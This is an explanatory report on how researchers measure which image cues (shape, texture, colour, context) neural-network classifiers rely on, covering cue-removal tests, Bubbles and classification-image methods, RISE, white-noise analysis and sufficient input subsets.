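# Which cues image classifiers rely on, and how far reliance differs between models

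## What it means for an image classifier to rely on a cue

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cow", "teapot" or "airliner". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which perform a long series of calculations using parameters learned from labelled examples. A cue is a property of an image that carries information about its class, and a photograph usually contains several. A photograph of a cow, for example, shows the animal's outline, the texture and colour of its hide, its distinctive muzzle and, very often, grass under it. Researchers study which cues a given network's answers depend on, and whether two networks with the same accuracy depend on the same ones.

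### From pixels to an accuracy figure

For each picture the network computes one number per class, the score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. With scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, class $k$ gets

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 3, 1 and 0 for cow, horse and sheep give shares of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The class with the largest share is the top-1 answer. If hiding the grass lowers the cow score from 3 to 2, the cow's share falls to 67%, but the answer is still "cow", so accuracy does not change. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) gives the usual definitions of error. Top-1 error is the proportion of images whose first answer is wrong, and top-5 error is the proportion whose true class is not among the five highest-scoring classes.

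Researchers usually train and test image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from Flickr and other search engines. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version in common use, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, 50 for each class. Each photograph carries one label, whatever else is in it. Dog breeds make up 120 of the classes and therefore 6,000 of the validation images, so a cue that only helps to tell one dog's coat from another can change overall accuracy by several points. In the average class, a single object covers about 36% of the picture, which leaves a good deal of room around it.

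Accuracy is the fraction of images a network classifies correctly, so two networks with the same accuracy can be right on different images. If two networks each score 80% on 50,000 validation images, they may be right on the same 40,000 images, or on two sets of 40,000 that share only 30,000.

Most comparisons involve two families of network. A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small filters across the whole image, so each layer combines neighbouring values, and information from distant parts of an object is combined only after several layers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. From the first layer on, self-attention lets every patch exchange information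 with every other, and the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. Networks built this differently can still have similar accuracy. After pre-training on the same 303 million images, one of their ViTs reached 87.76% on ImageNet and a very large CNN reached 87.54%. The two networks could rely on the same cues or on quite different ones and still get these scores.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. The network could therefore solve the task by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. All three rules pass any test drawn from the same source as the training pictures, so such a test can't show which one the network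 uses. When the experimenters broke the link between position and class, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had been using position. The network was fully connected, meaning that every pixel had its own weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that a CNN's design would have prevented it from using this shortcut. Architecture can thus rule out a cue, but both CNNs and ViTs can use most of the cues in a photograph.

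### Shape, texture and colour

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) gives working definitions of the three cues studied most in the literature. Shape is the information in contours and spatial arrangement. Global shape is the outline of the whole object, and local shape is the form of its parts. Texture covers repeated patterns and fine surface detail. Colour is chromatic information, considered separately from layout and texture.

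Shape, texture and color overlap as categories. A zebra's stripes, for example, are both contours and a repeating pattern. The boundary between global and local shape depends on the size of the pieces an image is cut into. Burgert and colleagues shuffle the tiles of a 3-by-3 grid to suppress global shape and those of a 6-by-6 grid to suppress local shape, and a different grid would move that boundary. Backgrounds and single distinctive parts can belong to more than one category, since a patch of grass is green and has a texture, but has hardly any outline.

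### Five claims about one cue

"This network uses grass to recognise cows" can mean at least five things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim about a cue is that it is *present*, meaning that the photographs contain grass, for example, and grass goes with cows often enough to be informative. This is true of the photographs before anyone trains a network. A cue is *encoded* if someone can recover it from the activations, the numbers that the network computes between the pixels and the scores. It is *sufficient* if it yields the answer with everything else hidden. It is *necessary* if the network no longer gives the answer once the cue is removed. It is *preferred* if it decides the answer when another cue points to a different class.

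A network's reliance on a cue is how necessary the cue is to its accuracy, measured by how much accuracy the network loses when an experimenter removes the cue. The network's losses for several cues make up its reliance profile.

Three of the examples that Geirhos and colleagues collect bear on different claims, though they are easy to conflate. Networks have labelled a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep, so the landscape was sufficient for that label. They have failed to recognise cows on a beach, which suggests that grass was necessary. They have also classified a cat with the skin of an elephant as an elephant, which shows a preference for texture over shape. The cow example is the hardest to interpret because a beach removes the grass but also adds sand and sea, which point to other classes. Those cues may have outweighed the cow itself, and the networks might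 have recognised a cow on a plain grey field. Much of the long dispute over whether CNNs rely on texture or shape depends on this difference between removing a cue and setting it against another.

A cue can also be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse. If either the outline or the hide alone would make a network answer "cow", both cues are sufficient and neither is necessary. If the network answers "cow" only when it detects a muzzle and a hide together, both are necessary and neither is sufficient.

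### Encoded cues that do no work

Because information is easy to read out of a network, the most tempting inference is that a network uses whatever cues it encodes. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested this inference on images whose cues they controlled completely. They rendered 100,000 images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and trained two CNNs, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name just one of the three properties while the other two carried no information about the label. They then froze each network and trained a decoder, a single linear layer with a softmax, to predict each property from the network's activations.

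Training made the irrelevant properties harder to decode than in an untrained network, but decoders still recovered them at better than the chance rate of 14.3% (each task had seven classes). A decoder also recovered colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, which had random weights and could not classify anything, so even perfect decoding of a property is not evidence that a network uses it.

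Hermann and Lampinen also trained models on images in which colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was almost perfectly decodable and shape much less so. In two of AlexNet's layers, shape was even harder to decode than before training, so training can make a cue less decodable even when it predicts the label perfectly.

To measure use directly, the experimenters trained networks on a simpler task, with strings of 32 ones and zeros instead of pictures. Half of each string held an easy cue, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half held a hard cue, which depends on a combination of inputs. The hard cue agreed with the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. They then measured reliance on each cue by testing the network on data where the other cue was uninformative. When the easy cue agreed with the label 80% of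 the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard cue, although the hard cue was more predictive. Decoders recovered the easy cue fairly well even when it predicted nothing. They recovered the hard cue reliably only when the tests showed that the network used it, and more powerful decoders did little better. These are small networks on artificial data, so the numbers do not apply to ImageNet, but one case is enough to show that a cue can be decoded from a network that doesn't rely on it.

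A proposition in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states that a decoder can recover a property from a network's internal representation even when the property has no effect on the output. In that case, an experimenter can set the property to any value without changing the probability of any answer.

How strongly a network encodes a cue is also a poor guide to how much it relies on that cue. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output an easy and a hard property separately, until both outputs were perfect on new data. The two properties then played equal parts in the output, but the easy one accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer, and a plot of the two main directions of that variation showed almost nothing of the hard one. Ranking the properties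 by their prominence inside the network would therefore wrongly suggest that it relied more on the easy one. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected.

### Two cues, four models, one accuracy

In a hypothetical task with two classes, cues A and B each point to the right class on 90% of images, independently of each other. Model 1 uses only A and model 2 uses only B, so both score 90%. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of images and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so exactly one is right on the remaining 18%, or 9,000 images in a test set of 50,000. Removing A lowers model 1's accuracy to 50%, which is chance, while model 2's stays at 90%.

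(The 82% is also what two models with unrelated errors would produce at this accuracy. Measures of error consistency correct for that baseline.)

A network may plausibly rely more on one of two cues that indicate the label equally well. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They gave networks two cues that were each 90% predictive, and the networks favoured the more available one. In one version the cues were the colours of a circle and a square, and a ResNet-18, a small CNN, relied more on the colour of whichever shape they had made larger.

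Two more models complicate the example. Model 3 answers by A, but uses B when a picture lacks A. Model 4 uses both cues and picks between their answers at random when they disagree. It is right on the 81% of images where both cues are right and on half of the 18% where they conflict, so it also scores 90%. There are also two ways to remove a cue such as A. Blanking leaves no trace of it, while scrambling gives it a random value, so it is still in the picture but no longer helps predict the label.

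| Model | Intact images | A blanked | A scrambled | B blanked | Answers by A when cues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A only | 90% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 2: B only | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| 3: A, with B as a fallback | 90% | 90% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 4: vote, coin for ties | 90% | 90% | 70% | 90% | 50% |

Models 1 and 3 give the same answer on every intact image and in every conflict, so only blanking A distinguishes them. Model 4 always uses both cues, but blanking either one doesn't hurt its performance, so an experimenter who blanked one cue at a time would conclude that it needed neither. Scrambling reveals that it uses both. Hermann and Lampinen's test, which makes one cue unpredictive, is a form of scrambling.

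In real photographs, cues occur together more often than A and B do, and some images are hard for every network. Two networks that rely on different cues will therefore usually agree more than in this calculation, so high agreement is weak evidence that they rely on the same cues.

### When a difference counts as a strategy

If two networks of similar accuracy lose different amounts of it when a cue is removed, the cause may be the random seed, which fixes a network's initial weights and the order of its training images. It may also be the training recipe, which covers the data, augmentation (random crops, colour changes and the like), objective, schedule and regularisation, or the architecture family. Comparing one downloaded CNN with one downloaded ViT usually changes all three at once, so the result applies only to that pair of networks until somebody varies one factor and holds the others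 fixed. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) compares several training methods on one architecture and several architectures under one method. Burgert and colleagues include the same CNN, ResNet-50, trained with an older and a newer recipe.

Variation between seeds is the baseline for judging the other two sources of variation. If ten copies of a CNN trained with different seeds differ from each other as much as they differ from a ViT, architecture explains none of the difference between the CNN and the ViT. Hermann and Lampinen found that the internal representations of separately trained networks had a correlation of 0.62 for pairs trained to classify shapes, but only 0.41 for pairs trained to classify textures. The copies therefore encoded images differently, but they may still have used the same cues.

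In the rest of this report, a strategy is a pattern of cue use that distinguishes one model or observer from another of similar accuracy and, most importantly, is stable.

The pattern of reliance has to hold across different images. If removing colour lowers model X's accuracy more than model Y's on one half of the test set but less on the other half, the difference is due to the particular photographs. The pattern also has to hold when the measurement is repeated. Many tests use random masks, noise or shuffles, and a new random draw should give nearly the same pattern for the same network.

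Stability across methods is the hardest to get. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the shuffled tiles of Burgert and colleagues with a smooth distortion, and compared it with blur at matched estimates of how much class information each had destroyed. Five CNNs then lost more accuracy without texture than without shape, the reverse of the earlier result. When two methods disagree, one of them may be faulty, or they may be measuring different things. Model 3 loses 40 points when A is scrambled and none when A is blanked, and both results are correct. It takes both tests to show that the model uses A but falls back on B when A is missing.

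## Bubbles and noise: inferring cues from responses to random masks

Random masks and noise can reveal cues that an experimenter never thought to test, whereas a test for texture or grass requires thinking of that cue first. The experimenter disturbs the image at random many thousands of times, groups the trials by the network's answer, and averages the disturbances within each group. Pixels that influenced the answer stand out in the averages. Psychophysicists, who study how physical stimuli relate to perception, developed this method for human listeners and viewers and call it response classification. It works on neural networks with few changes.

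### From tones in noise to classification images

Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, traces the method to a 1965 thesis project. Listeners in a standard hearing experiment reported whether noise contained a faint tone, and the student recorded the noise to look for features that correlated with their answers. The tone was so weak that he could find no trace of it in the recordings. He then narrowed the band of noise, played it only when a tone might occur, and repeated the same tape to average out the listeners' own variability. After these changes, the energy near the tone's frequency correlated with the answers. The filter that best predicted the answers was very narrow on trials with a tone and wider on trials without one. A listener using one fixed linear filter would not produce this difference.

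In the first visual version, from 1996, the observer judged whether two line segments were level. The left segment never moved, and the right one was either level with it or one pixel higher, so an ideal observer would ignore the left segment. Ahumada, who served as his own observer for 1,600 trials, gave weight to both sides. He was apparently comparing the two lines, presumably because he couldn't be sure of their exact position on the screen.

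In a task of this kind, a computer adds fresh noise to one of two images, called 0 and 1, and the observer answers 0 or 1. There are thus four kinds of trial. If $\bar n_{s,r}$ is the average noise over all trials with image $s$ and answer $r$, the classification image is

$$C = (\bar n_{0,1} + \bar n_{1,1}) - (\bar n_{0,0} + \bar n_{1,0})$$

The averages include only the noise, not the images. Extra brightness made answer 1 more likely at pixels where $C$ is positive and answer 0 more likely where it is negative. Pixels where $C$ is near zero had little influence.

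The formula has an exact meaning for an observer that compares each stimulus with an internal template. Murray, Bennett and Sekuler describe this standard model in *Optimal methods for calculating classification images*. The observer multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the products, and answers 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights are the template $w$. The sum may also include internal noise, so the same picture can get different answers.

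Ahumada's proof that $C$ recovers $w$ starts by rotating the coordinates of pixel space so that the first axis points along $w$. White Gaussian noise has the same statistics in every direction, so its components on the new axes are still independent. The noise affects the observer's answer only through its component on the first axis, so sorting trials by answer shifts the average on that axis and leaves the average on every other axis at zero. Each of the four averages is therefore a multiple of $w$, with a positive factor for answer 1 and a negative one for answer 0, and their signed sum, $C$, is also a multiple of $w$. Internal noise makes the factor smaller but doesn't change the pattern.

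The size of the factor depends on how rare the answer is. At 75% correct, the noise on an average error trial lies three times as far along the template as on an average correct trial, because the noise has to push hard to overrule the image. (Ahumada had noticed that the error averages looked clearer before he had the proof.)

### Bubbles

Gosselin and Schyns introduced Bubbles in 2001. Researchers using this method hide most of a picture, instead of adding noise to it, and infer which visible parts helped the observer answer correctly.

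1. The computer covers an image with an opaque mask that has a number of soft-edged windows, the bubbles, at random positions.
2. The observer names the object, and the computer records whether the answer is right.
3. The computer raises or lowers the number of bubbles to keep accuracy at a chosen level, often about 75%. An observer who was always right would give no information, since the masks on correct trials would simply be all the masks.
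4. After hundreds or thousands of trials, the experimenter adds up the masks from the correct trials and divides this sum, pixel by pixel, by the sum of all the masks.

With $c_i$ equal to 1 if trial $i$ was correct and 0 if it was not, and $M_i(x)$ for how open mask $i$ was at pixel $x$, the map is

$$B(x) = \frac{\sum_i c_i M_i(x)}{\sum_i M_i(x)}$$

This is roughly the observer's accuracy on trials where pixel $x$ was visible. If overall accuracy is 75%, a pixel with no influence also gets 75%, while a pixel in the left eye of a face might get 85%. Only differences from the overall accuracy indicate influence.

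Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, worked out what this map contains for an observer with a linear template $T$ who is discriminating between images $I_X$ and $I_Y$. Its expected value is

$$E[B] = u + v\,\big(b * b * (T \cdot (I_X - I_Y))\big)$$

where $b$ is the shape of one bubble, $*$ stands for blurring, and $u$ and $v$ are constants. The map thus shows the template only where the two images differ, and blurs it twice. Anyone who has the classification image can calculate the Bubbles map from it, but not the other way round. Gosselin and Schyns regarded the two methods as complementary, because one shows everything the observer's template contains and the other only the part that is useful for the task. Murray and Gold accept this for linear observers, for whom they consider Bubbles superfluous, and point out that for other observers nobody had established what the map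 measures.

Murray and Gold were more concerned that the windows might change the behaviour under study. They tested this with four discs, each with a wedge cut out, placed at the corners of an imaginary square. Observers judged whether the discs were turned slightly to make the figure "fat" or "thin". In the illusory condition the wedges faced inwards, so that people saw the sides of a square across the blank gaps. In the fragmented condition all the wedges faced the same way. Earlier experiments with added noise had shown that people used one or two whole sides of the illusory square, including the blank gaps, but only a single disc of the fragmented figure. When Murray and Gold showed the same kind of figure to three students through about 30 bubbles, all three used two or three discs in the fragmented condition, apparently relying on whichever piece was visible. The maps also couldn't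 show any use of the gaps, because a window over a blank grey area reveals nothing.

Murray and Gold think it unlikely that the noise was what distorted people's strategies. The contrast energy people need rises roughly linearly with the power of the added noise, starting from negligible levels, which suggests that they use the same strategy at every noise level. As a remedy, Murray and Gold propose a milder mask that changes each pixel's contrast by about 10% and leaves the whole picture visible. In a control experiment by Gosselin and Schyns, people did as well when they saw only the helpful regions of faces as when they saw whole faces. Murray and Gold reply that people might normally use one or two of several redundant features, which would also make accuracy the same in both conditions. In *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns* (2004), they still preferred added noise.

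The objection applies to networks as well. Model 3 of the earlier table uses cue A whenever it is visible and falls back on cue B only when A is hidden. Suppose a mask shows each cue half the time, independently of the other, and the model scores 90% when at least one cue is visible and 50% when neither is. It then averages 90% with A visible and 70% with A hidden, and the same two figures apply to B. The map therefore gives the two cues equal values, although B has no effect on any answer to an intact picture.

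### The same estimator on a network's scores

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko published in 2018, is nearly the same calculation. It draws a coarse grid of ones and zeros at random, enlarges the grid smoothly to somewhat more than the size of the picture, crops it at a random offset, and multiplies the picture by the result. The network processes the masked picture, and RISE records the softmax share $p_k$ of the class in question. Over $N$ masks, the map for picture $I$ is

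$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N\,E[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_k(I \cdot M_i)\, M_i(x)$$

The formula for $S$ replaces the right-or-wrong record $c_i$ in the formula for $B$ with the class's share, and it replaces the actual number of times a pixel was visible with the expected number, $N\,E[M]$. $S(x)$ therefore estimates the average share when pixel $x$ is visible. As with Bubbles, a pixel that makes no difference gets the overall average, not zero.

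If a mask lowers the share of probability the network gives the right class without changing its answer, Bubbles counts another correct trial, whereas RISE records the drop. RISE produces a separate map for each photograph, because it doesn't need to keep accuracy at 75% and a network can process thousands of masked copies of one photograph. But the masks still remove most of the context, and multiplying by zero fills the hidden areas with a particular value, which may itself affect the network's output.

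### Cars, people and AlexNet

In *Invariant object recognition is a personalized selection of invariant features in humans*, Karimi-Rouzbahani, Bagheri and Ebrahimpour (2017) used Bubbles to test whether different people recognise an object by the same parts, and whether a CNN uses those parts too. They rendered models of two sports cars and a truck in grey. Each model appeared in 13 conditions: a default view and three variations each of position, size, rotation in the picture plane and rotation in depth. One group of 13 people told the two sports cars apart, and another group of nine told one of the sports cars from the truck.

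Participants first practised on the unmasked pictures until they passed 80% correct. They then saw each masked picture for 50 milliseconds through 10 to 25 bubbles. The computer removed five bubbles after four correct answers in a row and added five if fewer than three of the last four were correct. This kept average accuracy at 76% in the first group and 75% in the second. Each participant did 7,800 trials in ten half-hour sessions, with 300 masks for each of the 26 pictures.

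For each person and picture, the experimenters made a map by dividing the sum of the masks from correct trials by the sum of all masks. They then drew 1,000 random subsets of the trials, each as large as the set of correct ones, and made a map from each. A pixel counted as diagnostic if its value in the real map was higher than 95% of its values in the random maps. For one person, the diagnostic parts of the first car in its default view were the rear window, trunk and rear post. For another, they were the headlights, hood, windshield and front bumper, along with small areas of the doors and windows.

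To measure such differences, Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues divided the diagnostic area that two maps shared by the sum of that shared area and the full area of each map. Between pairs of people looking at the same view, the average was 0.017 for the two sports cars and 0.029 for the sports car and the truck. Two regions of 100 pixels sharing five pixels would score about 0.025. For the sports car that appeared in both experiments, the score was 0.021 when the alternative was another sports car and 0.035 when it was the truck. Both experiments used the same pictures of that car, so people agreed more on its diagnostic parts when the alternative looked less like it.

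These figures may be low because people used different parts, as the paper's title claims, or because the maps are mostly noise. Each map comes from only 300 trials, and a pixel-by-pixel test at the 5% level marks about 5% of the pixels even when none of them matters. Two unrelated maps that each marked 5% of the pixels at random would score about 0.025, which is close to the measured agreement between people, though the true baseline depends on how much of each car the maps marked.

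A comparison of views gives some evidence that the maps are more than noise. The experimenters moved and rescaled the car in each pair of pictures to align the two, then measured how much one person's diagnostic regions overlapped. The overlap was significant for 11.5% of pairs in the experiment with two sports cars and 19.2% in the one with a sports car and a truck, compared with 5% expected by chance, so individual people did return to some of the same parts in different views. The average overlap between two views for one person was 0.028 in the first experiment and 0.031 in the second. Between two people for the same view, it was 0.017 in the first and 0.029 in the second. In the second experiment, then, a person's map resembled another person's map of the same view about as much as it resembled their own map of a different view. The paper does not compare maps from two halves of one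 person's trials for the same view, which would be the most direct test of a stable personal strategy.

Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues gave the same masked pictures to two artificial observers. The first, an ideal observer, compared each picture pixel by pixel with all 26 unmasked ones and chose the car in the best match. They added enough noise to bring its accuracy down to the human level. The second did the same with activations from AlexNet's third or seventh layer, without using AlexNet's own classes.

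People's diagnostic regions tended to follow the car. In about 70% of the pairs of views whose regions overlapped at all, the overlap was greater after the experimenters aligned the cars than at fixed screen positions. For both artificial observers, the overlap was greater at fixed screen positions in 62% to 82% of pairs, depending on the car and the layer. When the experimenters pooled all participants and correlated the resulting maps with the artificial observers' maps, 9 of 156 correlations were significant, compared with about eight expected by chance alone.

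The authors conclude that feed-forward networks do not explain how people recognise objects. The experiment does not fully support this, because matching a masked picture to stored views favours features at the same screen position, regardless of how the network would classify the picture with its own output layer. Pooling is also a problem, because if people use different parts, the pooled human map describes no individual and gave AlexNet little to match. The results do establish that observers can reach 75% to 80% on the same masked pictures with maps that have almost nothing in common.

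### Individual rats

Experiments on rats give clearer maps of individuals because each map is based on far more trials. Rosselli, Alemi and colleagues (2015), in *Object similarity affects the perceptual strategy underlying invariant visual object recognition*, trained rats to tell apart two computer-generated objects made of similar lobes. Three of six rats learned the task, and each then completed at least 3,000 masked trials for every view tested. The large central lobe of one object was mostly diagnostic for one rat but was associated with wrong answers for another. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, the objects looked less alike and the diagnostic features were much more consistent across rats.

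The pattern matches the one for people and cars, and it has the same weakness. With the similar objects, the rats scored only about 55% to 60% on masked trials, where guessing would give 50%, so part of the disagreement could still be noise. The idea that rats differ in their cues is much older than Bubbles. Zoccolan (2015), in *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats*, describes how Karl Lashley covered parts of figures in the 1930s and found that most of his animals did not use the whole figure. They used cues such as a projecting point, the relative areas of the figures and the distance between a figure and the frame.

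### A million pictures of noise

An experimenter can give a network a million pictures of pure noise and average those that it puts in each class. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, did this with a small CNN that was 99.2% accurate on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits 28 pixels wide. The network labelled most of the noise as 8, but the average for each digit from 0 to 7 was still recognisable as that digit. When they fed the averages back to the network, it classified all of them correctly except the one for 8, which it labelled 2.

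Borji and Lin then used the averages as a classifier, giving each real test digit the class whose average had the largest dot product with it. They did the same with averages from logistic regression, a linear classifier that scored 92.5% on the digits. The averages from logistic regression did not look like digits.

| Templates used to classify MNIST digits | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10% |
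| Average noise from the CNN | 25.8% |
| Average noise from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Average real image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% |

The CNN's maps look like digits, but they classify digits less accurately than logistic regression's maps, which look like nothing recognizable. The accuracy figures fit a simpler explanation than Borji and Lin's suggestion that the digit-like maps may mean CNNs extract features the way human vision does. Logistic regression scores each class with a linear template, which is close to the case Ahumada's proof covers, so its averages keep more of what the classifier uses. A CNN is not linear, so one average per class summarizes it poorly, even if that average resembles a digit. The CNN scores 99.2% and its template only 25.8%, so the template misses much of what the network uses to classify digits.

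With CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, the averages no longer resembled anything, but they still classified 23.7% of test images correctly. Average training images did only slightly better, at 28.7%. On ImageNet the method almost failed. Borji and Lin gave several pretrained CNNs a million samples of patterned noise at 32 by 32 pixels, although the networks had been trained on images of 224 by 224. ResNet-152, the best case, assigned no noise to 564 of the 1,000 classes, and its averages classified 0.18% of the validation images correctly, or about 90 out of 50,000, where guessing would get 50. DenseNet-201 assigned all million samples to just two classes. Networks evidently differ in how they classify noise, but that is little evidence of which cues they rely on in photographs.

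One remedy is to use noise that looks more like pictures. Borji and Lin built noise for the digits from 250 patterns extracted from the training images, and accuracy with the CNN's averages rose from 25.8% to 35.5%. On CIFAR-10 the same approach lowered accuracy slightly, to 21.7%. Such noise also biases the result, since averages of patterns taken from digits tend to look like digits.

Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2014), in *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, had used a related method with people. They drew 150,000 random points in the space of a network's features (or of simpler hand-designed ones), turned each point back into a picture, and asked online workers whether they saw a car, a television or some other object. Averaging the points that workers accepted gave a template that looked like the object, although the workers had seen only noise. When used to classify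 real photographs, the television template based on a CNN's features reached an average precision of 23.8%, against 2.6% for chance. The method also picked up a difference in colour between two groups of workers. When both groups looked for sports balls in noise from the same source, the template from workers in India showed a red ball and the one from workers in the United States an orange or brown one. Vondrick and colleagues conjecture that the workers in India were thinking of cricket balls and those in the United States of basketballs or American footballs.

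### Three regions and one map

Even with unlimited trials and no disturbance from the masks, a map with one value per pixel can't show how regions work together. Suppose a picture has three regions, a mask shows each one independently with probability 1/2, and there are two possible classes. When a model lacks the evidence it needs, it guesses and is right half the time. A region's map value is the model's accuracy when the region is visible minus its accuracy when the region is hidden.

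One model needs regions 2 and 3 to be visible together, and otherwise guesses with 50% accuracy. When region 2 is visible, region 3 is also visible in half the cases, so accuracy is the mean of 100% and 50%, or 75%. When region 2 is hidden, accuracy is 50%. The map value is therefore 0.25 for region 2 and, by symmetry, for region 3.

Another model uses region 2 alone on half the images and region 3 alone on the rest. When region 2 is visible, the model scores 100% on the first half and 75% on the second, where region 3 may or may not be visible, for an average of 87.5%. When region 2 is hidden, it scores 50% and 75%, for an average of 62.5%. The map value is again 0.25 for regions 2 and 3. It is also 0.25 for both regions in a third model, which can use either one on any image. Region 1 has a value of zero for all three models.

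| Model | Neither visible | Only 2 | Only 3 | Both | Accuracy over all masks | Map value, regions 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs 2 and 3 together | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| Uses 2 on half the images, 3 on the rest | 50% | 75% | 75% | 100% | 75% | 0.25 |
| Can use either | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 0.25 |

All three models classify intact images perfectly and have the same map. The table shows that they differ in accuracy on masked images, but Bubbles experiments deliberately keep that accuracy constant. Single-image maps, such as those RISE produces, would identify the model that switches, because each map would give 0.5 to one region and zero to the other. They would not distinguish the model that needs both regions from the model that can use either.

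To tell those two apart, we have to look at pairs of regions. The interaction between regions 2 and 3 is the accuracy with both visible plus the accuracy with neither visible, minus the two accuracies with only one visible. It is 0.5 for the model that needs both, zero for the one that switches, and −0.5 for the one that can use either.

Alemi-Neissi, Baldassi and colleagues (2012), in *Information theoretic and machine learning approaches to quantify non-linear visual feature interaction*, showed in simulations that ordinary Bubbles trials contain information about how an observer combines features. Their simulated observers looked for two features of an object and combined the evidence by multiplying it, taking the larger value or adding. For every pair of pixels, the researchers measured how much the product, the maximum and the sum of the two mask values revealed about the observer's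 answers. The combination that the observer used was the most informative. They also trained a classifier on single pixels and products of pairs to predict the multiplying observer's answers. It was right on 87% of new trials, and its largest weights were on the products.

The number of pairs limits this approach. A 7 by 7 grid has a manageable 1,176 pairs of cells, but a 224 by 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels. Testing pairs also misses any combination that needs three regions at once. Searching a given image for the smallest sufficient set of pixels avoids listing the combinations.

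## Sufficient input subsets: how few pixels a classifier needs

A sufficient input subset is a set of pixels from one image that yields the network's original answer, at or above a chosen confidence, when a neutral value replaces all the other pixels. Carter, Mueller and colleagues introduced the idea and a search for finding such sets in *What made you do this?* (2018). The search uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier. It chooses each new mask based on the network's responses to earlier ones, whereas Bubbles averages over random masks.

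### Backward selection

Let $f(x)$ be the probability the network gives its top class on image $x$, and let $x_S$ be the same image with only the pixels in $S$ left intact. The experimenter sets a threshold $\tau$, say 99%, and searches only images where $f(x) \ge \tau$.

1. Starting from the whole image, the search masks each remaining pixel in turn and records $f$. It then permanently masks the pixel whose removal leaves $f$ highest. It repeats this until no pixels are left, and stores the order of removal.
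2. Starting from the fully masked image, it restores pixels in reverse order, beginning with the last one removed, until $f(x_S) \ge \tau$. The restored pixels are the first sufficient set.
3. It masks that set in the original image and repeats both steps on the remaining pixels, which gives a second set with no pixel in common with the first, then a third, and so on. It stops when the remaining pixels no longer reach $\tau$.

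The first step continues after confidence falls below the threshold because confidence can rise again as more pixels are removed. Working backwards also helps identify pixels that matter only in combination. If two pixels raise confidence only when both are present, adding pixels one at a time would show no benefit from either one alone.

Removing any single pixel from a finished set drops the network's confidence below the threshold. The search has already tested every such removal, and even the least harmful one failed. It may still miss a smaller set that it never tested.

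The search can distinguish the three models that had identical Bubbles maps in the previous section. For the model that needs regions 2 and 3 together, it returns one set containing both. For the model that can use either, it returns two sets of one region each. For the model that switches between them, it returns region 2 on some images and region 3 on others. However, the sets can't overlap, so the search misses some alternatives. If a network needs region 2 plus either region 1 or region 3, the first set includes region 2, so the search can't return the other combination.

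### Scaling the search to ImageNet

For $p$ pixels, the first step takes about $p^2/2$ runs of the network, which is roughly half a million for a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 photograph and about four billion for a 299-by-299-pixel ImageNet photograph. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) presents an approximation called Batched Gradient SIS that needs much less computation.

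Each pixel $i$ has a mask value $m_i$, which is 0 if it is visible and 1 if it is masked. A single backward pass through the network gives the derivative $\partial f/\partial m_i$ for all pixels at once. This estimates how confidence would change if pixel $i$ moved slightly toward the fill value. The search masks the 100 pixels with the highest derivatives, recalculates the derivatives, and repeats. With this method, an ImageNet photograph takes about 900 rounds, and a batch of 32 images takes one or two minutes.

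The derivative describes the effect of fading pixels slightly, though, while the search removes them completely, a hundred at a time. The resulting sets can therefore be larger than necessary, and the guarantee about single pixels no longer holds. The sets are still sufficient because the last step checks the network's confidence.

### Accuracy on 5% of the pixels

Carter and colleagues trained three kinds of CNN on CIFAR-10 and searched for small sets of pixels that were enough on their own for 99% confidence. These sets averaged 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 pixels. On ImageNet, a pretrained Inception v3 CNN needed an average of 9.1% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. Most of these sets look like meaningless specks. The researchers use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier bases high confidence in a class on parts of an image that mean nothing to a person.

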